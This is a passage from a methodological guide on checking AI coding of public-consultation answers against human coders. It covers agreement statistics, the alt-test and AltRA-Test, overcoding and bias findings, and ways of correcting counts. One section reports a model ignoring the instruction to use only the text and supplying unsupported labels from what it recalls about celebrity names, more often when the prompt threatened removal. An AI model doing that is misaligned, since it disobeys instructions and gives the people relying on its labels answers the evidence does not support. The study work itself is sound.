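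Analysts often calculate such intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates kappa, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Like the intervals beside the transport department's counts, this one reflects only sampling uncertainty.

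### Comparing the AI with the agreement between people

An AI cannot be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with each other. The transport department says that variation among human coders makes a perfect score "effectively unachievable in many cases". Many studies therefore compare the AI–human kappa with the human–human kappa. If two trained officials reach only 0.60 on a difficult code, an AI that reaches 0.60 with each of them may be as good as a third official.

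This comparison is misleading when the people code the answers poorly. Suppose a code applies to half of the answers, the AI is right 85% of the time, and the errors made by the AI and the people are independent and equally likely in both directions.

| | People are right 80% of the time | People are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Kappa between two people** | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| **Kappa between the AI and a person** | 0.42 | 0.63 |

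The AI's labels are the same in both columns. It agrees with the careless coders more than they agree with each other, but with the careful coders it falls clearly short of their agreement with each other, even though its kappa is higher with them. A claim that an AI "matches human agreement" therefore means little without the human–human figure and a description of who the people were, what training they had, and whether they worked blind.

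An average across people can also mislead. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) imagine an exam on which an LLM scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The LLM scores above the human average of 60 but below two of the three people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alt-test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM can replace a human coder. It compares the LLM with each human coder separately, using the other human coders as the standard. The authority could apply it to one code as follows.

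1. At least three people code the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen answers, and so does the AI.
2. The authority leaves out one person, say Anna. For each answer, it calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same code as Anna, and what share gave the same code as the AI.
3. It counts the answers on which the AI did at least as well as Anna, and those on which Anna did at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
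4. It subtracts a margin, called ε, from Anna's percentage, because the AI is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The AI beats Anna if its percentage is higher than her reduced one by more than chance would explain, according to a paired t-test.
5. The authority repeats this for everyone else, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

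Suppose an expert, Anna, matches her colleagues better than the AI does on 12 answers out of 100, the AI matches them better on three, and the two tie on 85. Ties count for both, so Anna scores 97% and the AI scores 88%. With the expert margin of 20 points, the AI beats Anna, and it passes if it also beats one of the other two experts. With a margin of 10 points, it would lose to her. A pass therefore means that the AI is not much worse than the people, where the margin sets how much worse it can be.

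Passing the test also doesn't show that the counts are right. If the AI wrongly applied the code to all twelve answers on which it lost, its count would be about twelve percentage points too high. The test doesn't distinguish such errors from ones that cancel out.

The choice of margin can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues tried different margins with four LLMs on ten datasets, nearly every LLM passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with a margin below 0.05. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs they tested passed with the recommended margins, though sometimes only after they had changed the prompt. Newer models have since replaced all six. Results also differed within a dataset, which is another reason to test each code separately. On photographs of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on features involving color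 but did poorly on those involving shape.

Rare codes need special treatment here too. If a code doesn't apply to 95% of answers, an AI that never uses it will tie with a good coder on nearly every answer and pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. One of their datasets contains ratings of whether summaries are consistent with their source, and since 89% of the ratings are 5 out of 5, a model that always answered 5 would pass.

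Their solution is to weight each answer by the inverse of how common its majority code is. In a sample of 100 answers with five that deserve the code, those five would together count as much as the other 95. This prevents an AI from passing by never assigning the rare code. But by their formula, the 100 weighted answers give only about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, so the advice to code 50 to 100 answers does not hold for a code this rare.

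Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak coders to make an LLM look good. They ask researchers to describe the coders, report how well the coders agreed with each other, and use a margin below 0.1 if that agreement was low.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same people to code every answer in the sample, but large projects often spread the work over dozens of coders who each see only a few answers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version without this requirement, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. Each answer must still have at least three human codes, but the coders can differ from one answer to the next.

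In each round of the bootstrap test, a program draws a new sample of answers with replacement and picks three human codes for each answer. It then makes a copy of the sample in which the AI's code replaces one of the three, chosen at random, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both versions. If the replacement lowers alpha only slightly, the AI preserves most of what the human coders agree on.

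With three codes per answer, the largest acceptable loss is normally 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), or a tenth of the disagreement among the people. If the human alpha is 0.60, the alpha with the AI may fall to 0.56. The AI passes if the loss stays within this limit in at least 95% of the rounds.

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated coders whose accuracy they controlled. Models that were better than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Worse models passed less than 5% of the time. The test accepted more of the better models than the alt-test did at any given rate of wrongly accepted models.

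They then tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompting technique for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat generous, because each model got up to five attempts on the same items. On the other hand, 11 of the 18 were small models with downloadable weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique.

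The dataset mattered more than the model. With the default prompt, every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, where the alpha between human coders was 0.90. An authority therefore can't assume that a model that worked in someone else's project will work in its own.

One image dataset had known correct labels, which the average person got right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test separates better models from worse ones, although identifying an object in a photograph is much less open to interpretation than deciding whether someone has described hardship.

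Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items often suffice. Among the LLMs that passed with 300 items, all but one needed an average minimum of between 70 and 150 to pass. But their main simulations used four possible labels, and they found that yes-or-no decisions require more items. The authority's codes are all yes-or-no decisions, and some are rare, so 100 answers should be treated as a minimum.

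The margin also grows as human agreement falls, so the test is easiest to pass when the people are least reliable. In the simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold excludes a model that guesses, but it is far below the level at which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the LLM shares with the people. If officials and the AI both wrongly count "£3 is a joke" as hardship, their agreement will help the AI pass.

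An AI can pass the test for the coders as a whole and still be a poor match for some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test separately for 13 groups of coders, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only one LLM passed for all 13 groups, and the other three failed for Latinx coders. If the authority's coders are all drivers, an AI could pass by agreeing with drivers alone.

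### Agreement among models

Because human coding is expensive, researchers may measure how well several runs of a model agree with one another instead of comparing the model with people. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2026), Jain, Suh and colleagues had three LLMs each analyze an interview six times. The interviewee was a therapist who combines art therapy with the drug ketamine. The average kappa between runs was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare these figures with the 0.40 to 0.60 they consider typical of human coders, and estimate that the models cost $0.15 to $0.20 per transcript, compared with $20 to $40 for human coding.

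Comparing agreement between runs with agreement between human coders is misleading, because repeated runs test only a model's stability, whereas agreement between two people is some evidence that the codebook is clear. Nobody coded the interview by hand for comparison, and Jain and colleagues say that high consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. They still suggest that themes found in five or six of the six runs need "minimal human review", although a model can repeat the same misreading every time.

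Even the consistency is less impressive than the kappa suggests. None of Gemini's six final themes appeared in all six runs, and three appeared in only half. A team that ran the model once could easily have missed one of those themes.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models wrongly give the hardship code to the same 100 exaggerated complaints in a sample of 1,000 answers, and each also miscodes 20 other answers that the other model gets right. They agree on 960 answers, or 96%, but each is right on only 88%. Models trained on similar texts may well make the same mistakes.

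A model's confidence doesn't solve this problem either. The transport department examined the probabilities that its model assigned to its yes-or-no answers, hoping to show officials which codes were uncertain. The model assigned a probability close to 100% every time, even when human reviewers thought the answer was wrong.

Disagreement between models is more useful, because officials can read the disputed answers first. In the example, they would read 40 answers and find an error in each, but they would miss the 100 errors the models share.

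## What studies comparing AI and human coding have found

Before the transport authority codes a reference sample, its officials can use published studies to learn where to look for errors, but not to predict how accurate their own coding will be. Aco, Liu and Sari (2026), in *The Role of Generative AI in Advancing Educational Technology Research*, reviewed 30 studies that compared how LLMs and people coded interviews, focus groups and open survey answers. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 in the 22 studies that reported it, with a median of 0.72.

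The top of that range is too high, because the 0.91 comes from Jain and colleagues, who measured how well repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with one another, not with people. The highest figure the review reports from any other study is 0.84, for GPT-4o on mental health research.

Many of the other figures are probably too high as well. Aco and colleagues suspect that studies with good results get published sooner, and that some teams revised their prompts until agreement reached a target. Eight of the 30 studies used fewer than ten transcripts, and small samples often had higher agreement. Agreement also tended to be lower when the human coders were experts. On the other hand, 18 of the studies used some version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, and none appeared after 2025.

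In one study of Japanese clinical interviews, ChatGPT-4 agreed with human coders more than 80% of the time on descriptive themes but only about 30% on culturally specific ones.

### Variation between tasks

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) tested GPT-4 on 27 yes-or-no coding tasks from 11 social science datasets. They chose password-protected datasets so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. For each task, they refined the prompt on 250 texts, then tested it on 1,000 others.

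The median F1 was 0.71, but individual tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. In nine of the 27 tasks, either precision or recall was below 0.5. Even within one collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one label and 0.26 for another. The authority could therefore learn little from a good result on the hardship code about how well the model applies the "no card" code. Some labels were very rare, which lowers precision even for a good model. GPT-4 also did worse when a label depended on cultural knowledge or on the context of a conversation, and rewriting the prompt helped only slightly.

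The performance of newer models still varies from task to task, but much of the variation tracks how much people disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three people on 14 tasks from political science. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

| | Alpha between people | Alpha between a model and people (all models except Mistral 7B) |
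|---|---|---|
| **Seven tasks on which people agreed more** | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| **Seven tasks on which people agreed less** | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

Texts that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. In the first group of tasks, the models' average agreement with one person was 0.89 on texts that the other two people coded the same way, and 0.66 on texts that those two coded differently.

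The three people were the study's authors, all doctoral students, who coded without training or practice. They acknowledged that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The models therefore did about as well as attentive but untrained coders. GPT-5.5 had also helped write the codebooks, although the main findings held for three studies that had their own detailed codebooks. Rewriting one unclear codebook raised agreement between the people (alpha) from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models then reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

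Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay found a similar result in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (November 2026), which used an LLM to sort software-engineering papers into 22 problem areas. Two people coded a sample without seeing the LLM's labels or each other's, which left 88 papers to compare. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 between the two people, and 0.64 and 0.80 between the LLM and each of them. On a second question, about each paper's stance toward AI, kappa was 0.68 between the people and ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 between the LLM and the people. However, titles and abstracts state their subject more plainly than most answers to a consultation.

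### Overcoding

Models often apply codes more freely than people do. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues, August 2026) compared two human researchers with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. All four applied the same ten codes to 31 articles. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.70 between the two researchers, but 0.49 between the main researcher and GPT-5 and 0.51 between the main researcher and Gemini.

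| Times each code was applied | Researcher | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted** | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| **Better internal conditions** | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| **Other eight codes together** | 111 | 115 | 127 |
| **Total** | 138 | 181 | 183 |

Van den Berkmortel and colleagues suggest that the models code whether an idea appears in a sentence, while people code whether it matters to the article. This could explain many of the extra codes, but not all. For example, both models gave the exhaustion code to a hospital spokesperson's remark about administrative work, which didn't mention nurses.

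The table also shows that two codes account for 39 of GPT-5's 43 extra applications and 29 of Gemini's 45, which suggests a narrower problem than general overcoding. If the authority found the same pattern, it could start by rewriting two code definitions.

Some of the gap may come from how the text was divided into quotations. A researcher might mark three sentences as one quotation while a model codes each sentence separately, which would raise the model's count and lower alpha even if both interpreted the article the same way. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The authority can avoid the problem by applying codes to whole answers instead of quotations.

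Pangakis and Wolken also found overcoding, with GPT-4's recall higher than its precision on 20 of the 27 tasks they tested. But some models undercode. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs code teachers' messages to an AI assistant. GPT-4o left 41% of the messages uncoded, compared with 2% for people.

Instructions can reduce overcoding. GPT-5 did less of it after the researchers told it that not every sentence needed a code, and its total of 181 was measured after that change. Filtering codes by the model's stated confidence works for some models. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people had also assigned 83% of the codes to which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 17% of those in its lowest confidence range. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence was almost uninformative between 0.5 and 0.9. The authority would have to test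 filtering on its own codebook, since the transport department's model was nearly always close to 100% confident.

### Social-desirability bias

Survey respondents sometimes give the respectable answer instead of the true one, which researchers call social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested whether LLMs show a similar bias when they label tweets. The study used Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, three small models that were already old when it appeared in June 2026.

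| Share of tweets with the label | Published human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate speech** | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| **Opposes abortion** | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

The models erred in different directions on harmful content. Mistral labeled 60% of the harmless tweets as hate speech. In a separate test, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. A researcher who switched models halfway through a project could therefore see measured hostility rise or fall without any change in the tweets.

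Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right, but only by luck, so checking the total alone would not have revealed its errors. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the rest. These errors cancelled out because each came to about 14% of all tweets.

All three models understated opposition to abortion and overused the neutral label. If a model made the same errors in coding the bus consultation, a public that mostly opposed the fare rise would look divided.

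It isn't clear that social desirability is the cause. Many people state their position indirectly, and a weak model might choose the neutral label because it misses the implied position. Adding an instruction about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 37.1%, as the social-desirability explanation would predict, but it slightly raised Qwen's. Kotte's figures are weak evidence of how large current models behave. The authority can check its own model by counting, in the blind sample, how often the model labels opposed comments as neutral and how often it labels neutral comments as opposed.

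### Filling gaps from memory

A codebook may require information that a text doesn't contain. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether models supply that information from their training. In October 2026, they gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 celebrities. One text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't support a label.

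GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation for 17.0% of these texts, age bracket for 14.9% and country for 6.8%. It never did so when the same text used an unrelated, made-up name. The other two models never filled in any of these details, although all three models sometimes guessed gender from the name. When the text contradicted the facts of the celebrity's life, all three models followed the text.

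These errors are hard to catch because a label without support can still be true. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 359 such labels, and 354 were true of the celebrity. A checker who looked up the facts would approve those 354, and one who recognized the name might make the same mistake as the model. A random sample would also contain few texts of this kind.

Pressure in the prompt made the problem worse. When Wang and Song warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed, the rate of unsupported codes for occupation rose from 17% to 26%. Promising a bonus for every specific label raised it to 29%. An official who adds a stern warning about accuracy could therefore get more unsupported codes.

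Reminding the model that the person was not the famous namesake eliminated the errors for occupation, age and country, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. However, in texts that stated the person's gender, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 86% to 78%. The placeholder raised it to 100%, since the model could then rely only on the pronouns.

A famous name can also affect an AI's rating even when it doesn't affect its label. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated job applicants' suitability for leadership 0.28 points higher on a ten-point scale when they had a celebrity's name, although their profiles mentioned only hobbies.

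Wang and Song deliberately left the information being coded out of their texts, so their percentages don't predict how often this happens in a real corpus. Most answers about bus fares are anonymous, but the authority should be more careful with submissions from well-known organizations. If a charity famous for opposing fare rises writes only about bus shelters, a model might code it as opposing this rise. The experiment covered people and facts, so it doesn't show that this happens with organizations, but hiding the names before coding would be an easy precaution.

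### Biases that change a study's conclusion

In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) repeated part of a study of YouTube replies. The original study, which used human coders, had found no significant link between whether a video was satire and how often the replies to it were rational. Stolwijk and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B code 2,459 replies, using up to five prompts each. Newer models have since replaced all four.

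Most combinations of model and prompt agreed with the human coders on 84% or 85% of replies. Yet in the coding from all of them, satire drew more rational replies, and for most of them this link differed significantly from the human result. An analyst who used one of these models could have published a finding that the human coding doesn't support.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. If 20 coders were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, at least 13 would be right on nearly every reply. But at least 13 of the 20 combinations agreed with the human label on only about 80% of replies. A majority vote among models would therefore keep many of their disagreements with people. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with five newer models. Even when all five assigned the same code to a message, people had also assigned it only 63% of the time.

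Choosing the combination with the best F1 didn't help either. For rationality, combinations with a higher F1 tended to depart further from the human result. The only combinations whose link did not differ significantly from the human result used a prompt based on another study's instructions, and one of them agreed with the human coders on just 45% of replies.

The human labels may also contain errors, so the study doesn't prove that satire has no effect. But it shows that labels with a respectable accuracy score can still contain an error that matters to the comparison.

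### Applying a codebook and generating codes

An LLM that can apply a codebook well may still be poor at writing one. *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now superseded, on both tasks, using a one-hour discussion among four medical students about a training tool, divided into 48 passages.

For the first task, GPT-4o decided whether each of the researchers' 49 codes applied to each passage. It matched their decisions 96% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.71. Most codes were absent from most passages, which inflates the 96%. GPT-4o applied a code 151 times and agreed with the researchers in 94 of them, a precision of 62%. It missed 28 cases where they had applied a code, so recall was 77%. Some of its errors came from treating features that students had only suggested as things they had experienced. It also failed to give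 the code "history taking" to a passage about being able to "practice that history-taking".

For the second task, GPT-4o wrote 137 codes of its own. Two of the human coders judged that 31% matched a code in their codebook, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. GPT-4o's codes also left out 21 of the researchers' 49 codes.

This comparison was somewhat biased against GPT-4o because the judges had helped write the codebook they compared its output with. The prompt also required at least one code for every passage, and the shortest passage was two words long. But missing 21 codes is a serious failure, because GPT-4o could write up to three codes per passage.

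Themes written by a machine can be clear enough for people to apply. Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026), in *In your own words*, extracted themes from 1,004 Americans' descriptions of their race, gender and sexual orientation. People and an LLM then separately coded 100 answers for each of 24 themes, and the median kappa was 0.65. This shows that people could usually recognize the themes in the answers, but not that the list of themes was complete, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate question.

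Generated themes may also be too broad. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the LLM applied more codes per passage than a human analyst (2.33 against 1.85), but it used fewer different codes and grouped them into fewer, larger themes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compared how people and an LLM grouped comments about interacting with a robot. The groupings overlapped well above chance, but the LLM spread the comments that people had filed under "power dynamics" across three themes, so a reader of those themes could easily have missed that the comments had power in common. In the bus consultation, by contrast, the complaint about paying twice was lost when it was grouped under "fares too high".

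### When the model is right and the coders are wrong

Most of these studies count any departure from the human codes as the model's error, but people make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues tested this by having three trained people and five LLMs apply a codebook of 72 codes to the teachers' messages. The LLMs looked much worse than the people when judged by agreement. The average overlap between two sets of codes, measured as the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between a person and an LLM.

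An education researcher who had done none of the coding then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced each set. Of the 515 comparisons between a person and an LLM with a clear winner, the researcher chose the person's codes in 265 and the LLM's in 250.

| Model | Share of comparisons won against a person |
|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 59% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 58% |
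| **GPT-5.5** | 49% |
| **GPT-4o** | 40% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% |

Each figure rests on just over 100 comparisons, so only the last two differ significantly from 50%. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

The results differed more by code. The researcher endorsed 65% of LLMs' disputed uses of "inquiry and deep questions" and 23% of people's. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the figures were 27% for LLMs and 86% for people. Liu and colleagues think the models did badly on codes like tiered scaffolding because they had to infer a teacher's unstated purpose.

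The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on a code for English language skills, but the researcher endorsed only 30% of their disputed uses of it, compared with 61% of the LLMs'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared an overly cautious reading of the code. Caution could explain why they missed cases that the LLMs found, but not why the researcher so often rejected cases that only a human coder had found.

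These results depend on one researcher's judgment, and Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs. The researcher also chose between whole sets of codes, so a good code could be rejected because of a bad one in the same set, and a set with more codes may have looked more thorough. The study is good evidence that low agreement doesn't always mean bad coding, but weaker evidence about which codes to give to a model.

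People can also overlook a theme because they know the material too well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both made the portrayal of nurses as heroes a separate theme in the Dutch newspaper articles. The human researchers, who had already worked on the same data for another project, had given it less prominence. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues later described this as a possible blind spot.

The transport authority can settle such disputes with a blind adjudicator, someone who did not code the sample and can't see which decision came from the AI. In the sample of 1,000, the AI gave the hardship code to 120 answers that people had left unmarked. Suppose the adjudicator upholds the AI on 30 of them and the people on every other dispute. The AI's precision rises from 60% to 70%, and the number of real hardship cases rises from 200 to 230. The AI's count of 300 is then 30% too high instead of 50%.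 As with any recheck, the adjudicator should also see some of the agreements.

### Blind tests of the newest models

Few published studies have compared the models of late 2026 with people who coded blind. *Conduct Under Pressure* (September 2026), a study of how chatbots respond when a user pressures them, did so with six LLM coders, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The author and two trained student assistants each coded the same 50 transcripts without help from the models. The author then revised the human codes under written rules, reviewing the cases on which the models had disagreed.

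The study uses the human codes from before and after this revision. The original codes are a cleaner test of agreement because the models had no influence on them. The revised codes may contain fewer mistakes, but the person who made them had also written the codebook and was not an independent judge. Fifty transcripts are too few to say much about rare codes.

Wang and Song also tested recent models, but on texts whose correct coding was known, not against human coders. An authority that adopts a model from late 2026 will probably need to run its own blind test to learn how the model compares with people on ordinary answers.

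## Correcting counts and comparisons for coding errors

Suppose 10,000 people under 40 and 10,000 older people answered the bus consultation, and 20% of each group describe hardship. The AI never applies the hardship code to an answer that doesn't describe hardship, but it misses some that do. It finds 90% of the cases among younger people and only 60% among older people, perhaps because older people more often hint at hardship than state it. It therefore reports hardship in 18% of the younger group and 12% of the older group.

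The AI's total is a quarter too low, and the six-point gap it reports between the age groups doesn't exist, even though its coding is excellent by the usual measures. It is right on 95% of answers, its precision is perfect, and its kappa of 0.83 is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The textbook margin of error on the gap is only about one point, so the authority would have no statistical reason to doubt it. If the true figure for older people were 25%, the AI would report 15%, and the group with more hardship would appear to have less.

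### Accurate coders with misleading errors

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of a side effect. Three imaginary coders marked which records mentioned the side effect, and a logistic regression estimated the drug's effect from each coder's labels.

| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
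| **Random** | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| **Mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug** | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| **Mostly missed side effects in the other patients** | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder came closest to the truth because its mistakes affected both groups of patients equally. The second coder would have made the drug look much safer than it was.

Yang and Wang also had eight LLMs repeat the human coding behind two published studies. In the first, a trial of a literacy program, the effect was 0.44 using human graders' essay scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the LLMs' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the closest effect. The second study had found that Russian state television mentioned officials more with good economic news than with bad, but coding by two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

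Totals also vary with the choice of model and prompt. In the YouTube study by Stolwijk and colleagues, most combinations of model and prompt were about equally accurate, but all except four gave a share of rational replies that differed significantly from the share found by human coders.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that newer models produced a false trend. They used 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already judged. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in a thread according to the crowdworkers, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5.

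Most of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the nontoxic comments that didn't address anyone as "you" and 51% of those that did so four or more times. People address each other more often deep in a thread. Rewriting "you" in the third person in a sample of comments removed two thirds of the false rise. The crowdworkers had judged each comment without seeing the one it answered, so their judgments are open to dispute too, but the rewriting shows that the pronouns affected Haiku's judgments.

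Agreement statistics did not reveal which model would get the trend wrong. With both models set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku had a higher kappa than Google's Gemma 3 (0.31 against 0.26), yet Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling. Yue and Vance also prove that the estimate from a coder with a kappa of 0.9 could range from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

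### Correcting a total

A blind-coded random sample shows how far the AI's total is likely to be off, so the authority can use it to correct the total:

corrected share = AI's share in the whole corpus + average of (human code − AI code) in the sample,

where a code counts as 1 if the coder applied it and 0 if not. Each answer the AI missed adds 1 to the sum of the gaps, each answer it wrongly marked subtracts 1, and the rest add nothing.

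Suppose the AI finds a theme in 20% of the 20,000 responses. People blind-code 400 of them and find that the AI missed the theme in 32 (8%) and wrongly added it to 8 (2%). The AI therefore undercounted the theme by 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected figure is 20 + 6 = 26%.

The margin of error depends on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. If *d* is the share of answers on which the people and the AI disagree, *g* is the average gap and *n* is the sample size, the 95% margin is

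1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*) = 1.96 × √((0.10 − 0.06²)/400) = 3.0 points.

If the authority used only the 400 human codes, it would also get about 26%, but with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74/400) = 4.3 points. To reduce the margin to 3.0 points without the AI, people would have to code about 800 answers.

The AI's codes help because they show when the sample is unusual. Suppose people found the theme in 28% of the sample and the AI found it in 22%. The AI found it in only 20% of the corpus, so the sample probably contains too many answers with the theme by chance. The correction gives 26%, while the human codes alone would give 28%.

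Correcting with a poor AI's codes can make the estimate less precise than using the human codes alone. The code "no card" applied to 5% of answers, and the AI missed half of these and wrongly added the same number. With 1,000 blind-coded answers, the margin of error is 1.35 points from the human codes alone and 1.39 after correction. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the AI's codes count. At λ = 1 the formula is the one above, and at λ = 0 it ignores the AI's codes. The best value for "no card" is about 0.47, which cuts the margin to 1.2 points.

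### Correcting a comparison

To compare groups, the authority has to correct each group's share separately. Suppose people blind-code 200 answers from each age group in the opening example and find that the AI missed 4 cases among the younger people (2%) and 16 among the older ones (8%). The corrected shares are 18 + 2 = 20% for the younger people and 12 + 8 = 20% for the older ones, so the apparent gap came from the AI's errors.

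| Method | Gap between the age groups |
|---|---|
| **AI's codes, uncorrected** | 6 points, ± 1.0 |
| **Human codes alone** | 0 points, ± 7.8 |
| **AI's codes, corrected in each group** | 0 points, ± 4.2 |

Adding the average miss of 5 points to both groups would give 23% and 17%, leaving the false gap at six points. A common textbook method, which adjusts for the AI's overall error rates, would widen it. The AI's overall recall is 75%, and dividing both shares by 0.75 gives 24% and 16%, a gap of eight points. When Yue and Vance applied the textbook method to Haiku's codes, the false rise in toxicity also grew, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

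The corrected margin of 4.2 points also makes real differences easier to miss. If older people really mentioned hardship three points more often, a study with this margin would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

The correction works because the sample represents the answers nobody checked. If some answers were more likely to be sampled than others, the authority has to know by how much. In the example of missed medical appointments, officials checked half of the AI's 400 positives but only 300 of its 19,600 negatives. Scaling up the errors found in each group gave an estimated 80 false positives and 196 missed answers, so the corrected count is 400 − 80 + 196 = 516.

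Suppose the officials had lost track of how they drew the sample and treated all 500 answers alike. With 3 missed answers and 40 wrong codes in the sample, the average gap would have been (3 − 40)/500, or −7.4 percentage points. Applying that gap to 20,000 answers would lower the count from 400 to −1,080.

An answer with no chance of selection is a worse problem, because no weighting can make up for its absence. In the example with the corrected figure of 26%, suppose every answer the AI missed is among the longest fifth, and the officials skip those to save time. They would find only the wrongly added codes and correct the AI's 20% down to about 18%.

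### Three correction methods

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. The method uses the AI's codes unchanged and requires the checked answers to come from the same population as the rest. The AI's codes must also be independent of the checked answers, so officials can't use those answers to improve the prompt.

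Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed design-based supervised learning. It first trains a small statistical model to predict the human code from the AI's code and anything else known about the answer, such as its length or the respondent's age. The training is split so that the model never predicts an answer it has learned from. Every answer then gets the value

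prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of being sampled,

or just the prediction if nobody checked it. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for an answer that had a 2% chance of being sampled. If a person checks it and finds hardship, its value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.02 = 35.3. That is absurd for one answer, but the 98% chance of 0.3 and the 2% chance of 35.3 average out to exactly 1, the right code. The authority can then use these values in a regression that includes age, income and language together. The average is right however bad the predictions are, as long as the sampling probabilities are known and above zero. Bad predictions only widen the margins.

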